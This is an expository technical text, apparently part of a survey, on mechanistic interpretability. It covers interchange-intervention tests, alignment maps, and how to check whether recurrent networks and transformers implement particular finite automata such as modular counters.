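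Partial swaps can also succeed misleadingly. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a subspace can alter a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature under study. In November 2026, *Parasite Features* reported a related problem with linear maps, which can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesized variable. More expressive maps made spurious pathways more likely, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Even when a test finds such a feature, the network may still represent the hypothesized variable nonlinearly.

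### Counting programs compared by interchange accuracy

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Satchel Grant, Noah Goodman and James McClelland used partial swaps to compare the single-count program with the one that counts items and responses separately. Each sequence has 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger symbol, and the network must then produce the same number of responses and an end symbol. In one version of the task the items and responses use different symbols, and in another they share one.

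The single-count program, Up-Down, raises its count with each item and lowers it with each response. The other, Up-Up, counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Up-Up is a refinement of Up-Down, since subtracting its response count from its item count gives Up-Down's count. Swapping one variable can tell the programs apart, but swapping the whole state cannot. Suppose the base has reached 5 items and 2 responses, and the source 4 items and 1 response, so both have three responses left. After swapping Up-Down's count, the base still has three responses left, but after swapping Up-Up's item count, it has 4 − 2 = 2.

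Grant and colleagues trained five networks for each condition to above 99% accuracy and then learned an alignment from 10,000 swaps. They first limited the alignment to rotations, which keep the directions for different variables perpendicular, and then allowed other invertible linear maps, in which those directions can overlap. A trial counted as a success only if every later response and the end symbol were correct.

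| Network and map | Up-Down count, different symbols | Up-Up item count, different symbols | Up-Down count, shared symbol | Up-Up item count, shared symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 94.6% | 48.1% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| GRU, general linear | 99.1% | 91.7% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| LSTM, rotation | 99.3% | 54.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| LSTM, general linear | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

With rotations and different symbols, Up-Down scores clearly higher than Up-Up for both kinds of network. The general linear map nearly removes the difference. Grant and colleagues suggest this is because Up-Down's count is a linear function of Up-Up's two counts, and they consider the linear scores weaker evidence of which program a network has learned.

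The high linear scores for the item count also suggest that the networks retained more information than Up-Down requires. Up-Down is in the same state after 5 items and 2 responses as after 4 items and 1 response. If a network's complete state were also the same in both cases, no map could determine which item count to transfer, so at least one of the two swaps would give the wrong number of responses.

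The GRUs with a shared symbol matched neither program under rotation. In a plot of one network's states, the states moved along a line during the items, jumped back to the start of a parallel line, and moved along it at a speed that depended on the number of items. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program to imitate this, but it reached only 58.1% with a rotation. With a general linear map it reached 89.4%, and 72.2% on a network trained with different symbols, so using a general linear map does not guarantee a high score.

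They also found two neurons in an LSTM whose activity closely followed the count. Swapping both neurons achieved only 39.9%, so correlation was a poor guide to where to intervene.

Transformers, by contrast, matched a program without a running count better than they matched Up-Down. This program assigns +1 to each item and −1 to each response and adds up all these values again at every step. In two-layer transformers with rotary encodings, which mark each symbol's position, swapping these input values scored 80.0%, while swapping Up-Down's count scored 12.7%. The score for input values rose to 93.5% when filler symbols among the items broke the link between count and position. Grant and colleagues then replaced the whole vector at the latest position after the first layer. In 96.4% of trials, the output continued as it would have without the replacement, so this vector was not the complete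 state.

### How many algorithms fit one small network

Grant and colleagues compared a few programs chosen in advance. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a much more exhaustive search. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Formulas of depth at most three, built from AND, OR and negation, can express XOR in 56 ways.

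They tested two of these algorithms. For each, they searched for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values, and for ranges of activations that could stand for 0 and 1. They found 159 mappings with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

The reverse approach, which starts by finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, was even less decisive. It found 85 such parts. Interpreting the neurons in each part as logic gates gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per part, or 45,543 in total.

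These counts do not show that the network follows thousands of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm at two places in the network as two explanations. If a value passes through successive layers, one algorithm could be counted several times. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from added noise, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Still, the result shows that a perfect score for one algorithm does not rule out another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the alignment maps between a given pair of causal models are not unique.

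When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

### Does a rock implement every automaton?

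Philosophers debated an extreme version of this problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

Putnam begins with an automaton that has no input and alternates between states A and B. Outside influences such as gravity constantly change a rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven stages and count the rock's physical states in the odd-numbered stages as A and those in the even-numbered stages as B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton without input.

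Chalmers replies that this mapping reproduces only one run. An implementation must also support the transitions that the run did not use: if the system were in a state that maps to P, it would move to a state that maps to P's successor. Putnam's mapping does not ensure this for the rock. Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), defends the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning a record of one run, over a finite time. This leaves open whether the system implements the automaton in Chalmers's sense.

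Chalmers then shows that his requirement is easy to meet. Suppose a system has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every sequence of inputs, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it is given. The dial supplies counterparts for automaton states that no input sequence reaches. If the system produces the right outputs, it implements every automaton with the same relation between inputs and outputs. For example, a machine that always outputs 0, if it has an input memory and a dial, implements a machine that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result.

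The input memory has the same structure as the prefix tree, with a different state for each prefix. A function can therefore map the state after each prefix to the state that any chosen automaton reaches after the same prefix. This map preserves transitions, and it also preserves acceptance if the network's outputs are correct. So a correct network with an input memory has a state map onto the four-state counter, the eight-state counter and every other equivalent machine whose states are all reachable.

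Chalmers also considers what would follow if a system's mental properties depended only on the minimal automaton it implements. Automata with the same input-output behaviour implement the same minimal automaton, so two systems that behave alike would have the same mental properties, whatever happened inside them. The spliced-string result is similar for networks, because a whole-state test against the minimal automaton also depends only on behaviour.

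His solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a vector. A system implements one only if each component of the vector corresponds to a separate physical region and every combination of component values leads to the right next state, so a memory of the inputs is no longer enough on its own.

The binary counter shows why. Suppose one part of a network records the whole input and computes the high bit from its record, while another part keeps its own record and computes the low bit. The network is correct on every string. An interchange test with base prefix ε and source prefix 1 replaces only the low-bit part's contents with those from the source, then continues with 111. In the binary machine, the same swap gives state 01, and 111 takes it to 00, so the machine accepts. In the network, the high-bit part has recorded three 1s and gives 1, and the low-bit part has recorded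 four and gives 0. The resulting bits are 10, so the network rejects.

A system could pass such tests with records alone only if each part recorded the contents of all the others at every step. Chalmers calculates that with three parts, the records would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long within 100 steps. He concludes that no realistic system could meet the condition this way, though it remains logically possible. He also accepts that one system can implement several automata at once, and does not consider this a threat because few systems implement any given complex machine. In *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Shagrir is less content with simultaneous implementation and asks whether other theories can avoid it.

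### Unrestricted maps and the replies

Sutter and colleagues raise the objection again for neural networks, where the alignment map can remove the protection that separate parts provide. They prove that a perfect invertible map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, as long as different inputs always produce different activations. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer has activations that can produce any required output, and that the network has enough suitably ordered neurons for the algorithm's variables.

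If different inputs always produce different activations, every layer has an input memory. Chalmers's separate regions would still constrain the test if the parts were fixed in advance, but the map recodes the whole layer before dividing it into parts. The nonlinear map that turned Gray code into binary did the same on a small scale.

The theorem shows only that a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues could often learn one. They aligned a 410-million-parameter model with an algorithm for the sentence-completion task about Juana and Kristi. The model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet their most flexible map reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage, including before training. Linear maps did well only once the model could do the task. Flexible maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on randomly initialized networks when the task was to judge whether two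 pairs match. When a network cannot yet do the task, the map must be doing much of the computation.

One reply is to restrict the maps. The strictest choice, which corresponds to Chalmers's condition, requires each variable to have its own group of neurons. It would exclude the quarter-turn network's Gray code, since both bits depend on both x and y. Chalmers himself suspects that the condition is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can move a variable from one physical location to another. Geiger and colleagues report that an equality network had no alignment with separate groups of neurons but did have one after a rotation. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of maps. Sutter and colleagues answer that restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode information linearly, which is partly what researchers want to find out.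 *Parasite Features* adds that linear maps can be misleading too.

A more empirical reply is to require the map to work on new material. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network's structure and the hidden states that the test changes. Their learned maps generalized to unseen examples of the same kind, but interchange accuracy was low when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. An ordinary held-out sample is therefore a weak safeguard, and testing on entirely new names is a stronger one.

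Others doubt that a unique answer is necessary. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued in their reply to Makelov and colleagues that an alignment is useful if it lets researchers predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This argument is enough for someone who wants to control the outputs of the quarter-turn network, since either two-bit code works with a suitable map, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which code the network uses.

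## How to choose a reference automaton and build the test

The right reference automaton depends on what the researcher wants to know. The minimal automaton suits most tests of whether a network has learned a language. A refined automaton suits questions about which algorithm the network runs, and a coarser one can describe a network that makes errors. The choice also affects which strings the test should compare.

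### The case for each machine

The minimal automaton is a good default because every correct network has a state map onto it. If a network fails a whole-state swap against this machine, it misclassifies some string, so a poor choice of reference can't explain the failure. The machine is also unique, so researchers who agree on the task will test against the same one.

Another argument for the minimal automaton is that it leaves out distinctions that make no difference to the output. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives a practical reason to prefer explanations that do this, using Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at red things. Bob sees the pigeon peck at a scarlet target and is deciding which targets to buy to demonstrate its abilities. If he hears that it pecked at the target "because it is red", he can infer that crimson targets will work too, which he could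 not infer from "because it is scarlet". Likewise, someone who hears that a network accepts 1111 because the number of 1s is divisible by 4 can infer that it also accepts eight 1s.

A different question can require a more detailed automaton. Suppose a researcher wants to reuse a network to find strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by 8. The 45-degree network needs only a new output function, because its state already contains the count mod 8. The quarter-turn network would have to learn new states. Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, argue that researchers often want to predict what a system will do after further training, and that the choice of explanation should reflect this. A refined automaton is the right reference for predicting this.

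Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless structure. Automata can likewise be refined endlessly, so a researcher needs a reason to suspect a particular refinement, such as the network's architecture or an extra label in its training data. A perfect score on whole-state swaps does not provide one, because all equivalent automata get the same score.

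A network that makes errors has no state map onto the minimal automaton for the task, but it does have one onto the minimal automaton for the language it actually accepts, because it is correct on that language by definition. For the 180-degree network that accepts all even counts, this automaton is the parity machine. It accepts 11, as the network does, and it describes what the network tracks.

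The machine that matches a faulty network can have more states than the correct one. For example, a network that counts 1s exactly up to eleven and then rejects everything accepts only strings with zero, four or eight 1s. The minimal automaton for that language has ten states, one for each count from 0 to 8 and one for all higher counts, while the correct counter has four.

Geiger and colleagues discuss whether to describe a faulty network by the ideal algorithm or by one that includes the network's errors. Suppose a network judges whether two pairs of objects match, but treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly, the network implements only the algorithm that includes this mistake. But the ideal algorithm is simpler and may predict new cases better. It also lets a researcher say that the network misrepresents the pair, which is hard to say if the mistake is part of the algorithm.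 For the network that counts to eleven, the four-state counter predicts every verdict on strings of up to eleven symbols, but only the ten-state machine predicts that the network will reject twelve 1s.

### A procedure for the test

1. Fix the outputs and the allowed strings. In the running example, the network gives one verdict at the end, and every string over {0,1} is allowed. Changing either decision can change the minimal automaton.

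2. Minimize. Partition refinement reduces any correct automaton for the running language to q0, q1, q2 and q3.

3. List candidate refinements and merges. For each refinement, write down prefixes that it separates and the minimal automaton does not. The count mod 8 separates 1 from 11111, and a record of the last symbol separates 1 from 10. For each merge, write down the minimal states that it joins. The parity machine joins q0 with q2 and q1 with q3.

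4. Find a shortest distinguishing suffix for each pair of minimal states. If one state accepts and the other rejects, the suffix is ε. For the remaining pairs, work backwards: if a symbol a leads from a pair to another pair with suffix w, then aw separates the first pair. Handling the shortest suffixes first ensures that each result is as short as possible. In the running example, ε separates q0 from the other three states, 1 separates q3 from q1 and q2, and 11 separates q1 from q2.

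5. Sample the pairs evenly. Choose two states first and then a prefix for each, because randomly chosen strings may seldom reach some states, and the error bound for merged states is then very small. To draw a prefix of a given length that ends in a given state, count the strings of each shorter length that lead to each state. Then choose the symbols from last to first in proportion to those counts. Use a wide range of lengths.

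6. Run the swaps and record the results separately for each pair of states. An average can hide the fact that every failure comes from the same pair.

7. Test any new hypothesis on new strings. If the failures suggest a merge, the strings that suggested it are weak evidence for it, especially since merging states tends to make a machine easier to fit.

### Same-state and different-state swaps

Step 6 uses two kinds of swap. In a same-state swap, the base and source prefixes lead to the same minimal state, so the output should not change. For example, the base prefix 1 and the source prefix 11111 both lead to q1. Adding the suffix 111 gives four 1s in the first case and eight in the second. The network should accept both strings, so it should still accept the base string after the swap. The test should include suffixes with zero, one, two and three 1s, because each minimal state accepts only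 one of these four.

In a different-state swap, the prefixes lead to different minimal states and the suffix separates them. For example, with base prefix 1, source prefix 11 and suffix 11, the network should reject before the swap, when the count is three, and accept after it, when the count is four. A trial should pass only if the output changes in the predicted direction. The test runs each pair in both directions, so if it checked only the output after the swap, a network that always rejects would pass half of the trials. Requiring the output to change makes that network fail every trial.

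That network would pass every same-state swap, so a test needs both kinds of swap. Same-state swaps detect outputs that depend on irrelevant history, and different-state swaps detect failures to distinguish between states.

When the site is the complete state, a researcher can get the same results by running the network on the spliced strings. Swapping a smaller site can reveal more. In the 45-degree network, the vector is at 45° after 1 and at 225° after 11111. Replacing only the x coordinate of the first vector with that of the second gives a vector at 135°, which is the network's state after three 1s. If the suffix is 1, the network now accepts, although it rejects the base string 11. Across all eight base states and the four suffixes, this swap changes a quarter of the network's accept/reject outputs.

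In the quarter-turn network, 1 and 11111 produce the same vector, so the same test doesn't change the output. Therefore, if a network is right on every string but a same-state swap of x changes its output, the network stores extra history. An unchanged output doesn't rule out extra history, because the network may store it in a separate bit that never affects the output.

### Results for four networks

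The table below shows the results of the whole-state tests on four networks. Short prefixes contain 0 to 7 ones, long prefixes contain 80 to 87, and every count is equally frequent. The probe is a classifier that predicts the count mod 8 from the network's complete state after a short prefix.

| Network | Right on all strings of up to 11 symbols | Same-state swaps, short prefixes | Different-state swaps, short prefixes | Same-state swaps, one short and one long prefix | Different-state swaps, long prefixes | Best possible mod-8 probe |
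|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turn, four states | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 45-degree, eight states | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, two states | no | 100% | 67% | 100% | 67% | 25% |
| Counts to eleven, then rejects | yes | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

The probe distinguishes the first two networks, but the swaps do not. Each vector of the quarter-turn network is compatible with two remainders mod 8, so the best possible guess of the remainder from a vector is right half the time.

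Geiger and colleagues warned in 2021 that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In the 45-degree network, the difference between r0 and r4 never affects a verdict, so swapping whole states and checking the verdicts could not reveal a role for it. A researcher can still check whether the network updates this information correctly. If a swap moves the network from r0 to r4, reading a 1 should lead to r5, and the probe should then output 5.

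The parity network fails all different-state swaps between q0 and q2 and between q1 and q3. It passes those for the other four of the six pairs, which gives 67%. The parity machine merges exactly the pairs that fail, so the researcher can repeat the test on new strings with that machine as the reference, and the network then scores 100%.

The network that counts to eleven passes every test with short prefixes, and the probe succeeds on it too. If both prefixes are long, it also passes every same-state swap, because it always rejects. Same-state swaps reveal its error only when one prefix is short and the other is long. With a suffix that should lead to acceptance, it accepts after the short prefix and rejects after the long one. Testing the probe on long prefixes also reveals the error. The probe still scores 100% on the 45-degree network but only 12.5%, or one in eight, on the network that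 counts to eleven, because every long prefix leaves that network in the same state.

### Controls

A high score means little without a comparison. Several controls are cheap to run:

- **Majority answer.** Score a network that always gives the most common verdict. In the running example it passes all same-state swaps and no different-state swaps.
- **Untrained network.** Repeat the whole analysis, including any search for a site, on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Flexible alignment maps can score well even there. Probes need this control too: in the taxi experiment of Vafa and colleagues, a probe found the current intersection 10% of the time in an untrained transformer and at least 91% of the time in the trained ones.
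- **Random site.** Swap a randomly chosen subspace with the same number of dimensions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, used a similar control when they edited a network's activations: they compared each edit with one of the same size in a random direction.
- **Identical prefixes.** Use the same string as base and source. Any change in the output points to a mistake in the code.
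- **Complete state.** Compare whole-state swaps with ordinary runs on the spliced strings, to check that the site leaves nothing out.

### Compression and distinction

The two measures that Vafa and colleagues based on the Myhill–Nerode idea are behavioural versions of the same-state and different-state tests. Their models predict the next token, so the measures count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

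Their compression metric corresponds to same-state swaps. It takes two sequences that lead to the same state of the true automaton and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. For the taxi routes, they drew 30 continuations from the model after one sequence and tested them after the other. A single mismatch gave the pair a score of 0. More samples could only reveal more mismatches, so the reported score is an upper bound.

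The distinction metrics correspond to different-state swaps. Recall is the share of the true minimal separating suffixes that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's separating suffixes that actually separate the two states.

They applied the metrics to two existing transformers that predict Othello moves, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The last column of the table gives the share of games that remained legal when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

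| Othello model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not reported |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Older tests, which check whether the next move is legal and probe for the board, had found little difference between the two trained models. The championship model may be predicting good moves rather than legal ones. It could then give a legal but poor move a probability below 1%, which the metrics would count as a rejection. This problem doesn't affect the detour results, because they count only illegal moves.

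The taxi model trained on random walks scored 1.00 for distinction recall but only 0.50 for compression. A compression failure means that the model gets at least one continuation wrong after one of the two sequences. Splitting the true states, as the eight-state counter does, would not cause this by itself, because a correct refined network passes every same-state test. The 45-degree network in the table of four networks is an example. The compression score also depends on the length of the continuations, and the same model scored 100% when they were a single turn long.

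### What later work found

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk taxi model's activations on 146 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. They could decode the correct intersection from the activations after both routes in every pair, but 94 pairs failed the compression test. They then kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, which lengthened the continuations. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, and illegal moves became more frequent.

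They attribute this to overlap between the model's representations of thousands of intersections, which share a small subspace. On long and unfamiliar routes, the signal for the current position weakens, and a wrong intersection can become the most active one. Most of these errors are harmless, because intersections with similar representations tend to allow the same turns. An illegal turn becomes more likely when the signal weakens further and a less similar intersection becomes the most active. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

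This changes how to interpret a low compression score. If a deterministic model treats the same continuation differently after two routes, its complete states after those routes must differ. The decoding results suggest that the model represented the same intersection after both routes and that the difference was elsewhere in its state. The failures occurred during the continuation, much as the network that counts to eleven fails only once the count is high enough.

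Beckmann and colleagues also ran an intervention that resembles a different-state swap. They changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model's next turn would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and they counted a single success as enough for each intersection.

Other researchers have used the metrics to compare training methods. Ordinary next-token training does not force a transformer to summarize the past in one vector, because the transformer can look up earlier tokens instead. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a training objective that makes each final-layer vector predictable from the previous vector and the next token, just as an automaton's transition function gives the next state from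 the current state and the next symbol. They report that this produced more compact representations than next-token training.

Improving one metric can worsen the other. In the running example, merging all four states would give perfect compression but no distinction. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that bringing together routes with a shared future slightly reduced distinction precision on the taxi data. An additional training method improved compression without reducing precision.

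*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the metrics to neurons inside the network. Its compression score takes two prompts that lead to the same state and divides the number of neurons active after both by the number active after either. Its distinction score is 1 minus this ratio for two prompts that lead to different states. A correct refined network can score poorly on these metrics. If a neuron counts as active when its value is positive, the 45-degree network has two active neurons in r1 and none in r5, so this pair scores 0 for compression even though both states belong to q1.

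The metrics of Vafa and colleagues require the true machine to be a finite automaton. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) removes this requirement by testing only for soundness, which means that the model selects a valid next token after every valid sequence. The test searches for sequences where the model fails to do this. Soundness is a weaker condition than recovering the automaton, because a model that always selects "stay" on the line of five positions satisfies it.

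### Combining models when none fits every input

A network may follow one model on some inputs and another on the rest. Pîslar and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Their candidate models differed in which numbers the network had already added at a given layer. Up to layer 4, swaps supported the model in which the three numbers were still separate. At layer 11, only the model with the complete sum fitted. Between those layers, every candidate except the complete sum was only partly accurate.

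The complete-sum model scored 100% at every layer, but its only intermediate variable stores the final answer, so the score doesn't show how the network reaches that answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial. Swapping a network's complete state is a similarly easy test to pass.

They therefore divided the inputs among several models and assigned any left over to the trivial model. The strength of a combination of models is the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial models, and its faithfulness is its interchange accuracy. They used a greedy algorithm to search for the largest group of inputs on which each model reached a chosen accuracy.

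On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions with a required accuracy of 100%, single models covered about half of the 64 inputs or fewer, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When the required accuracy was only 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining models did not help. A researcher can thus explain more inputs by accepting more errors.

The accuracy for each group includes only swaps in which both base and source belong to that group. It excludes swaps that put a state from one group into a run from another, and in a state machine those may be the most informative. For the network that counts to eleven, one could use the four-state counter for strings with at most eleven 1s and "always reject" for the rest. Each part is accurate within its own group. But an automaton reads one symbol at a time, so it would have to switch from one part to the other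 at the twelfth 1, and the four-state counter is in the same state after eleven 1s as after three. Any single automaton that reproduces both parts needs at least the ten states of the minimal machine for the network's own language.

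## Where a transformer keeps its state, and which automaton fits there

A recurrent network passes everything it will use later through its state vector, so replacing that vector replaces the whole state. A transformer computes a separate vector for each position at each layer, and later positions can attend directly to earlier ones, so no single vector holds the whole state. A researcher therefore has to choose which vectors to test, and which automaton fits can depend on that choice.

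### The stored keys and values

Attention derives two vectors from each position at each layer. Later positions use the key to decide how much weight to give that position, and they add up the values according to those weights. Models normally store the keys and values so as not to compute them again. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes the process as a state update:

(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

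Here xₜ is the new symbol, hₜ contains the keys and values of all layers and all positions so far, and oₜ is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next symbol. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that updating h symbol by symbol gives exactly the same result as rerunning the model on the whole string. The keys and values are therefore the transformer's complete state, equivalent in role to the state of a recurrent network.

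This state grows with every symbol. In a model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, each symbol adds a key and a value in each layer, or 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers. The state also generally preserves the whole prefix, since the first layer's keys and values depend only on each symbol and its position. Two different prefixes then never share a complete state, so the transformer distinguishes every prefix, as the prefix tree does. If the transformer classifies every string correctly, its states map onto those of the minimal automaton, but this is trivial because any complete record of the input has such a map.

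Much of this history may be unnecessary. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a recurrent network with an unlimited hidden state, then limits that state by discarding keys and values. On four long-range tasks, the limited model performed nearly as well as the full one, in some cases with one eighth of the original key-value cache.

Even a single vector can preserve the prefix. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different final-layer vectors at the last position. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions, random initial weights and finitely many training steps. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two identical vectors. Rounding to a few values can make vectors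 coincide, as can deliberately giving two symbols the same embedding. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions.

Without positional encodings, the prefixes b and bb produce identical vectors at the last position in every layer of an ordinary transformer, because averaging two identical vectors gives the same vector. The complete states still differ, since the state after b contains one key and one value per layer and the state after bb contains two of each. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, use the identical vectors to prove that such transformers, with a fixed number of bits per value, cannot recognize the strings that begin with bb. The best one they trained reached 95.8% accuracy, while a variant in which each position attends only to strictly earlier ones reached 100%.

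### A correct model with a site that is too coarse

A transformer with a single attention layer can recognize the running language on strings up to any chosen length. At each position, attention computes the share of 1s so far. The share and the position together give the count of 1s, and the feed-forward part (a small network applied separately at each position) computes that count mod 4. The output at the last position determines whether the string is accepted.

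Suppose a researcher swaps part of this model's state after a prefix and then feeds it at least one more symbol. Base and source prefixes have the same length to keep positions aligned. The table gives interchange accuracy against the four-state counter, assuming that all combinations of base, source and suffix counts mod 4 are equally frequent and that the prefixes' last symbols are independent of the counts.

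| Site that the test swaps | What it contains | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latest position, before attention | the last symbol and its position | 62.5% |
| Latest position, after the feed-forward part | the count mod 4 | 62.5% |
| Keys and values of all positions | the whole prefix | 100% |

The vector before attention is the same after 101 and 111, which lead to q2 and q3, so no function of it can return the minimal state. The model still classifies every string correctly because later positions recompute the count from all the symbols. If this vector were the complete state, the model would have to misclassify some string.

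After the feed-forward part, the vector contains exactly the minimal state, so a probe would read that state perfectly. Swapping the vector still has no effect on later verdicts, because later positions attend only to the vectors from before attention. Similarly, in Grant and colleagues' transformers, swapping the whole vector at the latest position usually left the subsequent output unchanged.

A low score at one position therefore does not show that a transformer has lost a distinction. The transformer may have stored the missing information at another position, or may compute it only when needed. In deeper layers, Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that a vector may identify the entire prefix in exact arithmetic, but the vector may still contain the automaton's state only in a form that neither a simple map nor the later layers can use.

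### Composing transitions instead of stepping through states

If each layer carried out one transition, a string of T symbols would need T layers, but transformers usually have far fewer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string, so the one-layer counter is a shortcut.

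A more general method composes transitions, using the functions of the transformation monoid (from "add 0" to "add 3" for the four-state counter). On the string 10111011, this works as follows:

| Round | Blocks | Effect of each block, mod 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | +1, +0, +1, +1, +1, +0, +1, +1 |
| 1 | 10, 11, 10, 11 | +1, +2, +1, +2 |
| 2 | 1011, 1011 | +3, +3 |
| 3 | 10111011 | +2 |

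Applying the final effect to q0 gives q2. Eight symbols take three rounds, and a thousand take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers proportional to log T. For automata that Krohn and Rhodes's theorem breaks down into modular counters and simple memories, the number of layers need not grow with T. They also prove that no constant-depth transformer of reasonable width and precision can simulate any of the remaining automata unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most researchers doubt.

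For a network of this kind, a causal model of the intermediate layers is better built with one variable for each block of input symbols, whose values are the functions of the transformation monoid. The chain of states S₀, …, Sₙ is the wrong model for these layers. The function F(t, l) is the combined effect of the 2ˡ symbols ending at position t. It equals F(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) followed by F(t, l − 1).

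The two models predict different results for the same swap. In one example, the base is 10111011 and the source is 00001000. They contain six 1s and one 1, so the network rejects both without a swap. The swap replaces the base's vector at position 8 with the source's after two rounds. If that vector contains the state after eight symbols, the network ends in the source's state, q1, and rejects. If it contains the effect of the last four symbols, the network adds the source's +1 to the base's +3 for its first half, gets a count of 4, and accepts.

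Liu and colleagues trained networks of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution, though training was unstable. Accuracy fell when the proportion of 1s changed or the strings became longer. On parity, the errors were concentrated on counts of 1s that were rare in training. We would expect this if attention counts the 1s and the feed-forward part has learned which counts are odd or even only for those familiar from training. The activations between the two would then differ between strings with four 1s and strings with eight, even though both have even parity. The right reference there would be a counter with a separate state for every count, rather than the two-state parity machine. Liu and colleagues did not establish which algorithm each network used.

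### Permutations and a parity computed early

Later experiments looked for these methods inside trained language models. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) gave models sequences of rearrangements of three or five objects and had them output the current order after each one. The task with three objects resembles the game with three cups, except that any of the six rearrangements can be a move and the order of all the cups counts. The minimal machine has six states for three objects and 120 for five.

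For each task they generated one million sequences of 100 moves and kept 90% for training. Most experiments fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model that its developers had pretrained on general text. Li and colleagues then used a method called prefix patching. They changed the first move of a sequence, ran the model on the altered sequence, and restored the original vectors at one layer for all positions up to some point. If this brings back the original answer, the restored vectors still carry the effect of the first move to the output. They compared four possible algorithms:

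| Algorithm | What it computes | Restored prefix needed to bring back the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one state after another | grows by a fixed amount per layer |
| Parallel | the final state in a fixed number of layers | any prefix works up to some layer, and none works after it |
| Associative | effects of ever longer blocks | doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | parity early, then the rest by combining blocks | doubles if both answers have the same parity; otherwise patching stops restoring the full answer once the model has computed parity |

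Running the associative algorithm on eight moves shows where the doubling comes from. The first move's effect starts at position 1. After one layer, position 2 combines the first two moves, and the first move's effect will reach the final position through it. After two layers, position 4 combines the first four moves, and after three, position 8, the last, combines all eight.

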